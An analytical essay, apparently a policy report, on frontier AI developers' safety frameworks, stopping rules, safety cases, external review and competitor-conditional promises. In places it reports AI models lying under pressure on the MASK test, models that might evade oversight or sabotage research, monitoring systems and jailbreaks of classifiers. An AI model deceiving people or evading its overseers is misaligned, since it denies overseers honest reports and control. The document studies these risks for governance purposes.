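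Anthropic has since gone beyond research. Mathur reports that it has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing outside software with its own. These steps address the right threat, but an outside security assessor would have to establish whether they amount to SL4.

A rival that copied Anthropic's plan exactly would therefore still fall short of what Anthropic thinks is necessary. To its credit, the company admits this openly. It says it can't commit to the recommendations unless others do too, which is a better explanation for some of them than for others. A company racing against rivals may be unable to reach SL4 without falling behind, but giving someone other than the chief executive authority over the chief executive's access would barely slow it down.

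### What an adequate framework would add

The other components that critics want also differ in whether a company can adopt them alone or needs cooperation from rivals or governments.

A company with a numerical risk tolerance might say that it would accept no more than a one-in-10,000 chance per year of causing an event that killed over a thousand people. OpenAI's framework specifies how much harm counts as severe, and xAI's refers to more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage, but neither company says what probability of such harm it would accept.

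A company could publish such a figure on its own, but could not yet show convincingly that it was keeping to it. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, explains that risk assessment is easier for nuclear power because it concerns a limited set of events that could damage the reactor core, whereas AI risks are broad and vague, and there have been no comparable accidents from which to estimate how often they occur.

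A rough figure would still be useful because people would notice if the company relaxed it. But the right figure depends partly on how many other developers there are. If ten developers each accepted a 0.1% chance of catastrophe per year, and their risks were independent, the public would face a chance of about 1% per year.

Stopping conditions state what finding would make a company halt training or withdraw a model, who would give the order, and what would have to change before work resumed. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI shared the top score for stopping conditions in SaferAI's assessment, at 50%. OpenAI promised to halt development at its Critical level but did not cover withdrawing a model already in use. xAI wrote only that it "may" shut a system down temporarily.

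Anthropic still promises to delay highly capable models as needed if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make a good case for its own safety. Otherwise, it decides for itself whether to delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the company would stop if it ever came to believe AI could not be built safely, but he doesn't say what evidence would change his mind.

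A company can write and obey a stopping rule on its own if the halt is short. Anthropic's decision to delay its next training run shows that a leading developer can tolerate a delay of at least six weeks. If a company halted for several years, rivals would overtake it and the danger would reappear elsewhere. A long halt therefore needs agreement among developers or a law more than any other missing component does.

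By contrast, a company can look for unknown risks without its competitors' help. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on this, and the other three scored no more than 10%. Current frameworks test for a fixed list of dangers. A company could also let testers explore a model without a list, hold workshops with outside experts, and watch for unexpected uses after release.

Meta describes regular exercises to identify new threats and says it would add new types of risk to its assessments. OpenAI's first framework went further, with a dedicated programme to find new categories of risk and an admission that its list was almost certainly incomplete. The later version has no equivalent commitment. Such searches are worth doing even though they can't prove that nothing was missed.

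External review is harder for a company to arrange alone, at least if the reviewer is to have any power. A company can give outsiders confidential evidence and let them publish their conclusions, and Anthropic has gone further than most. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewers and can ask for a review at any time. But the reviewers receive a Risk Report only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it, and then have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to complete reviews before the board and trust consider a report, but has not promised to.

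METR's review in November 2026 shows what a reviewer can achieve without formal power. METR's staff saw extensive unpublished data and interviewed researchers. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they estimated that Anthropic's AI capabilities were improving roughly twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Based on that evidence, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

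Anthropic declared the threshold met five days after METR's review. The review may have hastened the decision or merely preceded it, since the company had already warned in a filing of 2 November that it might be close to the threshold, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*. The review appeared almost four months after the date to which the risk assessment applied, too late to affect how the company had used those models in the meantime.

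Anthropic also had the right to remove confidential information from the published review, and it removed a good deal, including parts of the analysis that most influenced METR's conclusions. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his defence that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious, but the removals mean that the public has to trust METR's judgement with limited means of checking it.

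A company could give reviewers real power by contract, for example by agreeing not to train a model without their approval. But it could also cancel the contract or choose more lenient reviewers next time. Evaluators who work inside the company would see problems sooner, but the company could end that arrangement too unless the law required it.

### Safety cases before training

The remaining component is the safety case, which safety-critical industries have long used. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments for deploying a system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, including training, so a company would have to make its argument before the model existed.

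Such an argument would also cover the period before release, when someone could steal the model or the model could sabotage the company's research. Documents that companies write to satisfy the law tend to cover this period in less depth. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers models the company has released to outsiders, but it covers internal models only in some cases, where a model might evade human oversight.

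To argue that a frontier model is safe, a developer usually claims that the model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, that controls would prevent harm even if it were, or that it is unlikely to try. Before training, the developer can only forecast what the model will be able to do, and such forecasts are unreliable. Claims about the model's intentions are also weak at that stage, because training will shape them. The developer therefore has to rely mostly on controls it can test in advance, such as securing the computing cluster, monitoring training, and pausing training for tests.

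Anthropic's August Risk Report shows roughly what such an argument looks like for existing models. The part on misalignment has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that unknown and severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely, and that Anthropic has considered the right threats. A critic can attack each claim separately and see what would follow if it failed. But the report describes risks the company has already taken on. According to Karnofsky, a Risk Report only has to describe the current level of risk, whatever it is, while a safety case has to show that the system meets a standard.

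OpenAI has gone further on timing. In 2026 it began to require safety cases before training, and it reported the change that November. Its 2025 Preparedness Framework had asked only for a report on what a model could do and another on the safeguards planned for it. The new practice shows that a leading developer can adopt this component without waiting for its rivals. The value of the practice depends on how strict the standard is and who decides whether a case meets it, and a company that judges its own cases has a strong incentive to find them convincing. Legislation that Amodei proposed in November would make a similar step compulsory by requiring developers to assess the risks from misalignment, weak monitoring and poor security before they begin training.

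### Strict promises or quick revision

SaferAI's researchers and their critics agree on much of this list. They disagree about whether companies should bind themselves to it now.

The case for strict promises is that outsiders can't enforce vague ones. If a company says it may pause "as appropriate", nobody can show that it has broken its word. If it says it will develop safeguards later, nobody can judge today whether they will be good enough. Companies are also most tempted to use any flexibility they have when a valuable model is almost ready, which is when the public most needs them to keep their promises.

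Stelling and colleagues found that companies had often weakened their frameworks when revising them. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" throughout its framework and dropped its commitment to outside testing of safeguards. It also removed specific capability thresholds from its draft, some of which Grok 4 had by then exceeded. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework no longer gave a numerical benchmark for automated research or named the three bodies that oversaw the company's decisions. It also allowed the company to justify a release by comparing its risk with that of competitors. Neither company clearly explained its changes.

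Other critics object to the weaker documents that companies write alongside their frameworks. Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms thezvi lists, complained that Anthropic was the first to add a separate "compliance framework" for legal purposes, and that the document set no binding rules for the internal use of models.

Karnofsky argues for flexibility because so little is known. His 2024 essay compared early frameworks to a rough first product that a software company releases to learn from its faults. Reaching the rigour found in nuclear power could take decades, and AI companies will not wait that long to build more capable models. He therefore asked critics to worry less about missing justifications and more about how often companies revised their frameworks and whether they resolved the questions they had left open.

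By 2026 he had some experience to draw on, and in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he argues that a promise made too early can divert safety staff from more important work, encourage people to satisfy the wording rather than the purpose, and turn colleagues against safety rules in general. He wants the most risk reduction for each unit of "business pain". People who think the risk of extinction is high will find that phrasing odd. He replies that rules that burden companies heavily and achieve little will not survive.

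His best example is security, where Anthropic's old policy led the company to concentrate on protecting model weights, especially by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. Karnofsky thinks those limits were a reasonable bet, but he worries that the company neglected duller work that would have protected it against many kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about what the policy required. Some thought the security standard required stopping skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available, while others thought the target was much easier.

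This got some support in November 2026, when Anthropic said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The disclosure suggests that a company could meet a demanding rule about model weights while leaving a lot of ordinary security work undone. It doesn't prove that the old policy was to blame, since Amodei says AI tools are finding problems on this scale across the industry.

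Karnofsky's argument is weaker on the highest levels of security. He quotes RAND's statement that SL5 is "currently not possible" to support his view that Anthropic could not soon stop state-backed thieves without a pause. But Anthropic's recommendation for automated research is roughly SL4. RAND's statement doesn't establish that SL4 is also out of reach for a company that wants to keep up with its rivals, though it may be.

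He also concedes that a company free to do the right thing is free to do nothing. Anthropic's current policy requires Risk Reports and a roadmap, but it can't ensure that either is good. He expects comparison to put pressure on companies, since outsiders can read their reports and see whose are better. That could work among companies that publish detailed reports. It will not do much to a company that publishes little, and even the published reports leave out some of the most important evidence.

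The disagreement is narrower for promises that don't require a forecast. Karnofsky's objections are strongest against those that do, such as a list of the exact controls a model will need in three years. They are much weaker against an internal audit function, a search for unknown risks or a named person with authority to stop a release. Developers can adopt these measures without predicting the course of AI research, and other industries have tested most of them for decades. SaferAI's own figures support the same conclusion, because they show the largest gap between typical and best practice in governance.

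Requiring every developer to list and justify each change to its framework would also help. Anthropic's removal of its general promise to pause was a larger change than most of those at xAI and Google DeepMind, but the company published a long explanation, so critics could dispute its reasons. Under this requirement, a company could still correct a bad rule quickly, and outsiders would have a better chance of telling a correction from a retreat.

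## Example, criticism and imitation among developers

When a company publishes its safety rules, other developers can copy them and critics can quote them. Setting an example is one of four ways Anthropic's current policy lists to promote the recommendations it won't promise to follow alone. The others are solving technical problems, working through industry groups and arguing for new policy. Anthropic can set an example and solve technical problems without a competitor's agreement or a government's help.

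### How an example puts pressure on a rival

Suppose one developer installs a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons, and its business keeps growing. A rival then has a much weaker case for telling its staff that such a filter would be too slow, too expensive or too annoying for customers. The rival's safety team can point to a working product when it asks for engineers, and journalists can ask why the company lacks a protection that its competitor has. If someone later uses the rival's model to make a weapon, the company will struggle to argue that nobody could have prevented it.

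A developer can also influence others by solving a technical problem that makes a safeguard cheaper. Even a company that doesn't care about its reputation may then adopt the safeguard, provided it costs less than the trouble it prevents. The inventor has to publish enough detail for others to build the safeguard, which may mean giving away commercially useful work.

Both methods work best on what outsiders can see. Anyone can read a framework or try to get past a filter, but a critic can't easily complain that one company's internal security is worse than another's when neither describes it.

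Publishing safety reports also restrains the company that publishes them. Anthropic released a report in May 2025 explaining how its ASL-3 protections worked. Karnofsky recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that when colleagues later discussed changing the protections, someone often pointed out that they would have to justify the change in the next update. He thinks how much pressure such reports put on other companies will depend on how worried people are about AI in general.

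### Who published a framework, and when

Anthropic's example is only one possible reason other developers wrote frameworks. The table lists the main publications alongside the other pressures companies faced at the time.

| Date | Publication | Other pressures |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy | Karnofsky and METR were promoting the idea |
| December 2023 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The same |
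| May 2024 | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | The Seoul summit took place that month |
| February 2025 | Meta's framework and a draft from xAI | The deadline companies had accepted at Seoul |
| August 2025 | xAI's fuller framework | xAI had missed the deadline, and researchers had criticised it in July |
| December 2025 | Twelve frameworks in all | The Seoul pledge and new laws |

OpenAI's framework is the most likely case of a developer directly imitating Anthropic. OpenAI published it three months after Anthropic published its own, before the Seoul pledge and before any law required a framework. But METR and Karnofsky had been promoting the same idea, so OpenAI might have written something similar even if Anthropic had published nothing.

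The evidence is weaker for later adopters. In its February 2026 announcement, Anthropic wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months", but Google DeepMind took eight months. Meta took 17 months and published only when the Seoul deadline arrived. xAI's draft consisted largely of placeholders, according to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by Gallagher of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. xAI took another six months to produce a fuller version.

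The deadline explains the timing of Meta's and xAI's documents better than admiration for Anthropic does. Anthropic may still have influenced them indirectly, because governments asked for a kind of document that leading companies had already shown they could write, but such influence is slow. If the leading American companies are only a few months apart, as Amodei estimates, a rival that waits 17 months to copy a rule may release several dangerous models first.

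The developers that imitated Anthropic's policy also copied its form more closely than its strength. Two years after Anthropic published the first version, the typical framework in SaferAI's assessment scored about half as high as Anthropic's.

### Classifiers against biological weapons

Classifiers provide a better test of Anthropic's influence because they change what a model's users can do. In October 2024 Anthropic published a non-binding plan for its future protections, which it hoped would be useful to organisations building similar systems. Under the plan, classifiers would score each answer while the model was still writing it, so that the system could step in without making the user wait for a complete check. After the conversation, a small, cheap model would flag anything suspicious for a stronger model to analyse more closely. When someone discovered a new jailbreak, staff would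 retrain the classifiers to recognise it.

Much of the difficulty lay outside the research, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into the systems that serve customers and keep them cheap enough to run. Other staff had to handle complaints about harmless requests that the classifiers blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure partners offering Claude on their own platforms ran the same protections. A rival that read the October plan would have learned how the classifiers worked but would still have had to do all this work itself.

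Anthropic switched the protections on in May 2025. In February 2026, it reported that it had done so at reasonable cost and that "some companies" had introduced similar classifiers against biological weapons.

That is modest evidence of imitation, because Anthropic didn't name the companies or show that they had followed its design. OpenAI's own rules, for example, required protection against misuse before it released a model at its High level for biology, so it had a reason to build something similar anyway. Anthropic did show that a leading developer could run such classifiers and stay competitive, which made it harder for others to call them impractical.

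It is also not enough for only some companies to follow the example when the danger is this one, since an attacker blocked by one model can try another. Setting an example may stop working at higher thresholds, because a company can't demonstrate a safeguard that it can't build alone.

### Rival researchers on Grok 4

Rival developers can be useful critics because they know good practice first-hand. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it published nothing about how it had tested the model for safety. Fortune (2025) reported that Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless" and a departure from the industry's best practices.

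Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, made a similar complaint, according to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*. He pointed out that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek usually published system cards, documents that explain how a company evaluated a model. He added that DeepSeek's R1 was easy to jailbreak but at least sometimes needed a jailbreak, implying that Grok 4 often didn't need one.

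Barak's argument shows how an example is supposed to work. He could list four competitors that already published system cards, so he didn't have to persuade anyone that the cards were a good idea in theory.

xAI published its fuller framework the next month. The criticism may have hurried it along, but the document was already half a year overdue, and Gallagher doesn't connect the two events. As SaferAI's researchers found, the new version was also weaker than the draft in several respects.

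It did contain one clear rule, that xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model stays honest under pressure. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was meant for programming. Gallagher answers that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it writes and runs code, since it acts with less supervision. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time, just inside the limit.

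So xAI became somewhat more open after the criticism, but it's hard to show that it became more careful. The openness was still of some use to critics. In July they could complain only that xAI had published nothing, but by the end of August they could compare a test result with the company's own limit and see that it had released the model anyway.

### An OpenAI researcher on Anthropic's tests

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, publicly criticized Anthropic for the weak tests it used to rule out a dangerous ability to automate AI research.

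Anthropic's evidence was thin when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The model had done so well on most of the company's automated tests that the tests were no longer very informative. Anthropic relied mainly on surveying 16 employees on whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The company reported that none of them thought it could.

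METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), completed in April, found several faults in the survey. The lowest probability employees could choose was "less than 50%", so someone who saw a 40% chance and someone who saw none would have given the same answer. The survey's title and introduction told employees that the company would use it to decide whether the model needed stronger safeguards. Anthropic contacted the five employees whose initial answers suggested higher risk to clarify those answers. METR saw no sign of strong pressure from the company, but worried that people might feel less free to give an alarming answer in conversation. One of the five never directly answered the question, so the claim about all 16 was inaccurate.

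METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model was automating an important field of research. Brown's complaint about the quality of Anthropic's tests was therefore reasonable, even though the company was probably right about this model.

METR expected Anthropic to correct its statement about the survey. In April Anthropic clarified its remaining threshold for automated research, which readers had found ambiguous. The company meant AI capabilities improving twice as fast, a much higher bar than researchers becoming twice as productive. When Anthropic declared the threshold met in November, it relied on the overall rate of progress, which is closer than a staff survey to the evidence METR had recommended.

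Brown can't take much credit for these changes, since METR and other readers had made more detailed complaints. The largest change, removing the separate threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, was part of the February rewrite, which Karnofsky had been urging inside the company for about a year. Public criticism did not cause that change.

Critics could attack Anthropic's survey because Anthropic had described it. A company that publishes nothing avoids such detailed criticism and may face only one round of complaints about its silence. Unless critics treat silence as worse than a flawed disclosure, companies will learn from criticism to say less.

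### Watchdogs and employees

Watchdog groups have less technical knowledge than rival developers but no competing product to sell. The Midas Project compares companies' actions with their written commitments. In February 2026 it questioned Google about an improved version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult reasoning. The new version had scored 84.6% on a demanding reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new safety evaluations after any "material increase in performance".

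According to Gallagher, a Google spokesperson first said that the existing evaluations still applied because Deep Think ran on the older model. When asked again, Google said it had done additional safety evaluations. A week after releasing the new Deep Think, it launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on that model all along. If she is right, people used a new frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor. The questioning led Google to give a fuller answer but didn't delay the release.

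A dispute with OpenAI the same month ended even less conclusively. OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High for cyberattack capability, a level at which its framework called for safeguards against misalignment. The company acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the standard, but argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the rule was meant only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. It had no robust way to measure that ability. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, both thought the wording was clear. Gallagher notes that no independent body could settle the question before the model's release.

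Embarrassment has sometimes worked better at getting developers to disclose information. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) credits OpenAI with publishing one of its internal policies in full, but OpenAI did so only after the press revealed that the policy contained highly restrictive non-disparagement clauses. The exposure did not prompt its competitors to follow, and no other company in the index had published its equivalent at that time.

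Employees have more leverage than outside critics, because they can see internal decisions and the company needs them to build its next model. In July 2026, AI company employees published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei later wrote an essay with almost the same title, and both Anthropic and OpenAI held back some of their work before the end of the year.

The order of events suggests the letter may have had an influence, but there were other possible causes. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face in the same month, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to slow down whatever its employees thought. The letter is a more plausible influence on Anthropic, since Amodei said no incident had prompted his company's delay. But Anthropic was also facing evidence that its models were speeding up AI research.

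### Is there a race to the top?

The case for a race to the top is that developers now do many things that almost none did before September 2023. Twelve have published frameworks. System cards became so common that researchers at two rival companies treated xAI's failure to publish one as a breach of normal practice. Some developers have classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. Competition also pushes companies to fix faults that customers notice, because a company whose model misleads users or ignores their instructions loses business to rivals whose models don't.

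Pressure from customers is weakest on the most dangerous risks. Customers notice when a chatbot lies to them, but not when a company protects its model weights badly or skips a test for biological weapons. Most would never be harmed if the filter were missing, and some would be glad to avoid its false alarms.

A deeper objection is that making companies safer on average does not ensure that none of them behaves recklessly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (December 2025) found that even the strongest companies lacked concrete safeguards and independent oversight. The rest were still far behind on basic transparency after more than two years of good example.

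Reputation also matters less in some places than in others. In its summer 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute gave failing grades to the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai). It cautioned that the index rewarded self-governance and information-sharing, which are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that China already regulated advanced AI. A low grade from an American nonprofit is unlikely to trouble these companies much, though they may face other kinds of pressure at home.

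In February 2026, Anthropic counted the spread of frameworks and classifiers as successes, along with the laws that built on them. It had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act together, but it admitted that this had mostly failed because its tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed one. Anthropic could justify extra precautions for its own model on uncertain evidence, but the same evidence was a poor argument for asking everyone else to take them.

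This account is fair, though it comes from the company with the most to gain from a favourable one. The successes it lists are mostly documents, plus one safeguard that puts little burden on developers. The company doesn't claim that its example led any rival to adopt a burdensome safeguard or delay a model.

A developer's example can also lower standards. Gallagher predicts that if the company with the strongest reputation for safety minimises its binding commitments, the rest of the industry will follow. Williams and Freund had a similar fear about the February rewrite.

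In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky responds to the charge that Anthropic started a race to the bottom by dropping its promise to pause. He argues that a company with little interest in safety would have abandoned its own promise as soon as keeping it became difficult, so Anthropic's example did the public little harm. He also thinks that dropping the promise at the last possible moment would have sent a much worse signal than revising it early and publishing the reasons. He may be right about the least careful companies. The argument is less convincing for a company in the middle, whose safety staff could previously defend a burdensome rule by pointing out that Anthropic had it too.

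Clauses that let a company relax its rules when competitors are less careful may already have spread by imitation. Anthropic added one in October 2024, OpenAI six months later, and Google DeepMind after that. Each company had its own reasons to want such a clause, so the order doesn't prove imitation, but this evidence is at least as good as the evidence that Anthropic's rivals copied its classifiers.

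## Promises that depend on what competitors do

A developer that doubts that its rivals will follow a good example can tie its promises to what they do. It might promise to adopt a costly safeguard if its rivals do, so that careful rivals know they won't lose ground to it. Or it might reserve the right to drop a safeguard if a rival doesn't have one. Reserving this right protects the developer's business, but it gives the least careful company some influence over everyone else's rules.

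### Anthropic's three scenarios

In Appendix A of its current policy, Anthropic promises to do more in three scenarios.

| Scenario | Trigger | Evidence needed | Promise | Delay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | It has built, or is about to build, a highly capable model, and no competitor will do so soon | "Clear evidence" about competitors' progress | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
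| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has built, or will soon build, a highly capable model can make such an argument | "Strong evidence" about all of them | "Meet or exceed" their overall risk reduction, as far as it can tell | Yes, until it matches them |
| A competitor has one better safeguard | The safeguard is a significant improvement on Anthropic's own, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | "Strong evidence" that the competitor has implemented it | Make a "significant effort" to match or beat it | Not necessarily |

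A "highly capable" model is one that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. The promise about a single better safeguard applies to less capable models too.

If Anthropic is ahead, its promise to delay lasts only as long as its lead. Suppose it is four months ahead of everyone else and needs a year to secure its model weights. It would hold back for about four months and could then proceed with eight months of security work unfinished. The promise is still useful, because a company with a lead can be cautious more easily than one without. Amodei acknowledges that a leading company has more power to raise other companies' safety standards but also speeds up the whole field. The promise partly addresses this problem, because Anthropic would use its lead to work on safety.

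The promise to match careful competitors is more fragile because it depends on all of them, so one careless or secretive company can release Anthropic from it, however well the others behave. If each of four relevant competitors independently had a 90% chance of being able to make a strong argument, the chance that all four could do so would be only about 66%. Anthropic might reasonably decide that a 66% chance wasn't strong evidence.

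In both scenarios, Appendix A obliges Anthropic to delay only if it has good evidence about other companies, so it can go ahead when it is unsure. By contrast, it switched on its ASL-3 protections because it couldn't show that the risk was low. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement.

Many plausible situations fall between the two. Since November 2026 Anthropic has considered its automated-research threshold met, so it presumably has a highly capable model or will have one soon. But Amodei says the leading US companies are only a few months apart, and outside reviewers have found serious weaknesses at all of them. Anthropic probably can't show either that it has a clear lead or that every competitor is safe, and if it can't, the appendix requires no delay.

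The promise about a single safeguard is the easiest to trigger. Williams and Freund call it a valuable addition and want other companies to copy it. For example, OpenAI has a new monitoring system, which Constantin reports has a computing overhead of about 20%. Anthropic would have to make a significant effort to match that system if it had strong evidence that the system was much better than its own, and if it could run something similar at a comparable cost. However, Anthropic judges both the benefit and the cost, so an outsider would struggle to prove that it had broken the promise.

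### Arguing from other companies' risk

When Appendix A does not require a delay, Anthropic can still defend a release by arguing that its marginal risk is small because competitors' models would leave the public in much the same danger anyway.

If Anthropic decides that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry and justifies going ahead partly on marginal risk, its policy requires its Risk Report to compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors and explain how the comparison affected the decision. The report must also describe any benefits of continuing and what the company has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal risk argument plays a "major role", the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the report.

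The rule gives the trustees a veto when competitive pressure is likely to be strongest. Its weak point is the word "major", because the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls on how to interpret the policy. One of the two people whose decision the trustees would review may therefore also decide whether they get to review it.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI brief, warns of a more general problem, which is that small increases in risk accumulate. If ten developers release models one after another and each raises the existing risk by 10%, every developer can honestly call its own contribution small, but the total risk ends up about 2.6 times what it was at the start. The brief adds that this accumulation is even more likely if companies assess marginal risk inaccurately. A company that wants to release a model has a motive to overestimate the danger its rivals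 already pose, and two companies could each cite the other's model as the reason its own adds little risk.

Anthropic's definition offers some protection because it counts only the risks that other systems "unavoidably" pose. On a strict reading, it would exclude any risk from a rival's model that a regulator or a joint agreement could still prevent.

### Clauses that let a company do less

The escape clause that METR proposed in 2023, which Karnofsky quotes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, would have been embarrassing to use. A developer would have had to admit that its scaling was "no longer safe", state clearly that AI systems, including its own, posed immediate catastrophic risks, and keep working with governments on limits that would bind every developer. Karnofsky would now tone down this language. He thinks it relied on tests showing that a model had become dangerous more clearly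 than they actually do. A chief executive with ambiguous test results would probably never make such a statement, so the clause might have been unusable in the cases it was written for.

Anthropic's own clause, in force from October 2024 until the company rewrote its safety framework in February 2026, required the company to admit less. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic promised that if it lowered its safeguards because a competitor lacked them, it would invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the risk.

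OpenAI's provision dates from April 2025. If a rival releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements", OpenAI wrote. Before doing so, it would

- rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed
- publicly acknowledge the adjustment
- assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

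The sentence drew criticism within a day, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, as Fortune (2025) reported.

The public acknowledgement is the most useful of these conditions because it would warn governments and customers that standards were falling. The others are weaker than they look. A rival's release of a dangerous model triggers the clause, but it also makes the third condition easier to satisfy, because OpenAI can argue that a second such model adds little to the overall risk. And if the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still be more protective than the rival. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, so the provision may change.

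Google DeepMind's provision lets it justify a release by comparing the release's risk with that of competitors. This is closer to ordinary marginal-risk reasoning than to METR's emergency exit.

A promise to match stronger competitors and a right to relax safeguards when competitors are weaker could produce the same safeguards if every developer knew exactly what the others were doing, but they differ when information is poor. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and would lower them only if competitors fell short, whereas it now starts from a lower level and will adopt stronger ones only if others do or if it has a clear lead. Since evidence about competitors is usually incomplete, the starting point will often determine how strong the safeguards are.

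### A two-developer game

A simple game with illustrative numbers shows when conditional promises can help. Two developers, A and B, each choose strong or weak safeguards. Strong safeguards lower a developer's payoff by 2. If its rival chooses weak safeguards, the developer with strong ones also loses 3 in business to that rival. Each developer suffers a harm of 0 if both choose strong safeguards, 4 if only one does, and 6 if neither does.

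| | B is strong | B is weak |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strong** | A: −2, B: −2 | A: −9, B: −1 |
| **A is weak** | A: −1, B: −9 | A: −6, B: −6 |

If B has strong safeguards, A loses 1 with weak safeguards and 2 with strong ones. If B has weak safeguards, A loses 6 with weak safeguards and 9 with strong ones. A therefore does better with weak safeguards whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both choose weak safeguards and lose 6 each, although they would have lost only 2 each if both had chosen strong ones.

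Now suppose that weak safeguards carry an extra penalty, p, such as lost customers, more expensive capital or a fine.

| Size of penalty | Best reply to a strong rival | Best reply to a weak rival | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Weak | Weak | Both weak |
| Between 1 and 3 | Strong | Weak | Both strong or both weak |
| Above 3 | Strong | Strong | Both strong |

When the penalty is below 1, a promise to adopt strong safeguards if the rival does achieves nothing, because each company would gain by breaking it once the other had complied. When the penalty is above 3, neither company needs the promise. Between 1 and 3, each company wants to do whatever the other does, so a promise that both believe can move them from weak safeguards to strong ones.

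How sure each developer must be about the other depends on the penalty, p. In the middle range, choosing strong gains A p − 1 if B is strong and loses it 3 − p if B is weak. A should therefore choose strong when the probability that B is strong is greater than (3 − p)/2. A must be more than 75% sure of B if the penalty is 1.5, but only more than 25% sure if it is 2.5. More outside pressure can thus make up for some uncertainty about a rival, as can better verification for some lack of pressure.

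In the game, each company chooses only once, whereas developers release new models every few months. Repetition can discourage cheating, because a company that cheats has to expect its rival to respond. With no penalty, a company that cheats gains 1 in the first round, then loses 4 in every later round if the rival switches permanently to weak safeguards. It gains nothing overall as long as it values each round at least a fifth as much as the one before. But this deterrent works only if the rival notices quickly and the company expects the competition to continue on similar terms. A developer that thought a few months' lead in automated research would be decisive might cheat anyway.

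### Whether developers can check one another

Developers know too little about one another's safeguards to rely on promises that depend on what competitors do. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI complained of making major safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". It gave the example of its pause in September, when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to work on safety and security, at what it called a real competitive cost.

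OpenAI wants shared standards under which developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before moving past each level of capability. To help define those levels, it published figures on its models' perplexity over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI considers it the closest available approximation to a model's IQ.

A competitor could not safely base a promise on these figures. They come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders can't verify them, according to a TechCrunch report cited in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also accepts that the figures are hard to compare between labs and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

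Reliable figures could help Anthropic judge whether it had a clear lead, but they wouldn't show how well OpenAI protected its model weights or monitored its models, which Anthropic would also need to know. For competitors to learn this, companies would have to give outside evaluators access to evidence they now keep confidential.

### Is this a coordination problem?

Karnofsky doubts that better promises would solve much. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he writes that he doesn't "think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem", and that improving such coordination isn't a key goal of these policies. He accepts that slowing down might be right for Anthropic if it could be sure the rest of the industry would slow down too, but he doesn't find that plausible.

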